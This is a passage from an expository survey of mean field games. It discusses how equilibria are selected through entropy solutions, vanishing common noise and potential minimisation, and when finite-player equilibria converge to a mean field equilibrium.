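In this game the shock lies at x = 0. Y is positive for x > 0 and negative for x < 0, so players prefer the majority state. Since s is the time remaining, curves that run into the shock as s increases move away from it in real time. If the initial split is uneven, exactly one equilibrium fits the entropy solution, and the initial majority remains the majority in that equilibrium.

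Bayraktar and Zhang prove that the finite-player equilibria converge to this one when η = 0 and the initial distribution is uneven. The main step is to show that a player never chooses to leave a state that at least half of the others occupy. Without involuntary jumps, the majority then cannot lose members, so the population never reaches the shock. Y is smooth away from the shock, so standard convergence arguments apply.

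Bayraktar and Zhang leave open the case of η between 0 and ½, where involuntary jumps can carry the population across the shock. If the population starts evenly split, they expect it to go to either side with probability ½, as in the simulations. There would then be no deterministic limit, contrary to the conjecture, although both one-sided equilibria appear to be stable.

The conjecture also fails for some uneven starts. Suppose η = 0, T = 5 and 55% of players start in state 0. By the theorem, large finite populations move toward state 0. But the mean field game also has an equilibrium in which state 1 gains the majority at about time 0.1 and almost everyone ends there. Near this equilibrium, a small change in expectations changes the response by less than half as much, so the equilibrium is a stable fixed point. However, it is not a limit of the finite-player equilibria.

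### The same result with a terminal reward

Bayraktar and Zhang adapted their proof from *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018). The game in that paper has two states, −1 and 1. Jumping at rate a has cost ½a², and ending in state x has terminal cost −Mx, where M is the population's final mean. The game is a two-state relative of Bardi and Fischer's, which has the same terminal cost.

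One can solve the equations by hand. If the starting mean is m₀, an equilibrium with M > 0 satisfies

(1 − M)(1 + MT)² = 1 − m₀,

and one with M < 0 satisfies (1 + M)(1 − MT)² = 1 + m₀. From an even start there are three equilibria for every T > ½. Uneven starts require a longer horizon, but never longer than 2.

The game has a potential, the total effort minus ½M². For T = 2 and m₀ = 0.2, so that 60% of players start in state 1, the equilibria are as follows.

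| Final mean M | Share ending in state 1 | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | −0.24 |
| −0.07 | 47% | 0.01 |
| −0.83 | 8% | −0.11 |

Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues prove that from any uneven start, the finite-player equilibria converge to the mean field equilibrium given by the entropy solution, which here is the one in the first row. They also prove that this equilibrium minimises the potential.

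### How common noise restores uniqueness

*Uniqueness for Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (Foguen Tchuendom, 2016) shows that adding common noise to a game with infinitely many equilibria can reduce them to one.

A simplified version of the model is enough to see why. Players move according to dX = a dt + σ dW + σ₀ dB, where W is individual noise and B is common noise. Each minimises the expected value of

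∫₀ᵀ ½a² dt + ½( X(T) + g(M) )²,

where M is the population's final mean. Let g(M) = −kM for |M| ≤ 1/k, and let g stay at −1 or 1 beyond that range. Players then want to finish near −g(M), which is on the same side of the origin as the crowd.

Suppose T = 1 and the starting mean is 0. Without common noise, players know M in advance, and the average player covers half the distance to the target. An equilibrium is therefore a solution of

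M = −½g(M).

For k < 2 the only solution is M = 0. For k = 2, every M between −½ and ½ is a solution, as in Foguen Tchuendom's counterexample. For k > 2 the solutions are −½, 0 and ½. Individual noise doesn't change these solutions, since it averages out over the population.

With common noise, the current mean μ is random and players can only estimate g(M). Let q be their estimate. In equilibrium,

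dμ = −(μ + q)/(1 + T − t) dt + σ₀ dB and dq = Z dB, with q(T) = g(μ(T)).

The second equation means that the estimate changes only in response to common shocks, and Z, which is also unknown, measures how strongly.

Shortly before the end, q is a single-valued function of μ, and one can extend this function backward in time. Without common noise, it steepens until it jumps, and several equilibria then become possible. Common noise keeps the function smooth because players average over a range of possible final means.

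The system is nondegenerate because noise acts directly on μ. Foguen Tchuendom uses a 2002 theorem of François Delarue to show that such a system has exactly one solution for every σ₀ > 0 and every horizon. The proof requires functions of the mean, such as g, to be bounded and Lipschitz, but it does not require monotonicity.

### What remains as the noise vanishes

*Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game* (Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, 2018) studies a game of this kind with three equilibria, which correspond to M = −½, 0 and ½ in the simplified version. As σ₀ tends to zero, the unique equilibrium with common noise converges to ½ or −½, each with probability ½, so the middle equilibrium is not selected.

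The finite-player equilibria without common noise have the same limit. The average of N independent shocks of strength σ behaves like a common shock of strength σ/√N, so a large finite population is also subject to weak common noise.

After a change of variables, q satisfies

∂ₛq + q∂ₓq = ½σ₀²∂ₓₓq,

where s again increases with the time remaining. This is Burgers' equation with diffusion. Letting the common noise vanish is therefore the same limit that defines the entropy solution.

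The outcome is random only because the population starts exactly on the shock. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom say that their method also covers other starting means. For those, the only equilibrium that remains is the one in which the mean keeps its initial sign.

The middle equilibrium has the lowest cost for players in this game, so one might instead expect them to settle on it. In the simplified version, a player's effort cost and terminal cost are each ⅛ higher in the equilibria at ½ and −½ than in the middle one.

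However, this comparison depends on a term in the expanded terminal cost, ½g(M)², that is the same for all players and that none of them can influence. Removing it changes nobody's behaviour, but makes the cost of the outer equilibria ¼ lower than that of the middle one. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom conclude from this kind of ambiguity that minimising the players' cost is of limited use for choosing an equilibrium.

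The potential does not have this problem. In this example, it is the average player's effort plus ½M² plus the integral of g from 0 to M. For k = 4, it equals −⅛ at both outer equilibria and 0 at the middle one, so the equilibria that remain are its minimisers.

### Convergence to minimisers of the potential

A natural conjecture is that the finite-player equilibria of any potential game converge to minimisers of the potential. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, prove this for games in any number of dimensions whose costs resemble those above, with the population's mean entering through the gradient of a smooth function.

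The N-player game has no potential, but Cecchin and Dianetti average the players' equilibrium equations and obtain the optimality conditions of a control problem for the population's mean. The cost in this problem differs from the potential of the mean field game by a term of order 1/N, and the mean receives noise of strength σ/√N. For large N the game has exactly one equilibrium, and its mean solves the control problem. As N grows, the extra term and the noise vanish, so every limit of these equilibria minimises the potential.

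The minimiser is unique for almost every starting mean, and the finite-player equilibria then converge to it. If two minimisers mirror each other, each has probability ½ by symmetry. In a game with full rotational symmetry, the population can leave the origin in any direction, and in the limit all directions are equally likely. Cecchin and Dianetti obtain the corresponding result for vanishing common noise.

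Cecchin and Delarue had already used vanishing common noise for potential games with any finite number of states, in *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* (2020). Their noisy game includes an extra cost, chosen so that the game keeps a potential, and a force that pushes the population away from distributions in which some state is empty. As the noise and this force vanish, the equilibria converge to minimisers. In their 2022 paper on the master equation, they prove that the minimiser is also unique in continuous space for almost every starting distribution, in a suitable sense.

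### When common noise is not enough

Common noise can restore uniqueness only if it affects the feature of the population on which the equilibria differ. Suppose the terminal cost is ½k(V)(X − M)², where M and V are the mean and variance of the final positions. Let k fall from 1 at V = 1 to 0 at V = 4, so players want to be near the average only if the others are. If effort costs ½a², T = 1, the initial variance is 4 and there is no individual noise, each player divides her distance from the average by 1 + k(V). The final variance therefore satisfies

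V = 4/(1 + k(V))².

Both V = 1 and V = 4 are solutions. Common noise shifts everyone by the same amount and leaves their distances from the average unchanged, so both equilibria exist at every noise level.

In general, the noise has to disturb the whole distribution to restore uniqueness. Delarue uses an infinite-dimensional noise in *Restoring uniqueness to mean-field games by randomizing the equilibria*. For finitely many states, *Finite state Mean Field Games with Wright-Fisher common noise* (2021) uses a noise from population genetics and proves uniqueness if a sufficiently strong force keeps states from becoming empty. In *Mean field games with common noise*, Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2016) prove that equilibria exist under very general assumptions, but they need additional assumptions for uniqueness.

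### When the finite games do not decide

Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues mention examples with finitely many actions in which the mean field equilibrium is unique but the finite games have several equilibria. One sequence of these equilibria converges to the mean field equilibrium, and another does not. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium for a certain class of mean field games* (2025) also gives examples with several finite-player equilibria, which in one case converge to a population split equally between two points. That split is not a mean field equilibrium.

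The convergence theorems above depend on special structure. The entropy solution is available when one number describes the population, such as its mean or the share of players in one of two states. With more states or dimensions, the master equation generally becomes a system that is not a conservation law. Cecchin, Delarue and Dianetti avoid this difficulty by using a potential. Epidemic games generally have neither structure. The SIR model needs at least two numbers to describe the population, and its non-separable Hamiltonian rules out a potential.
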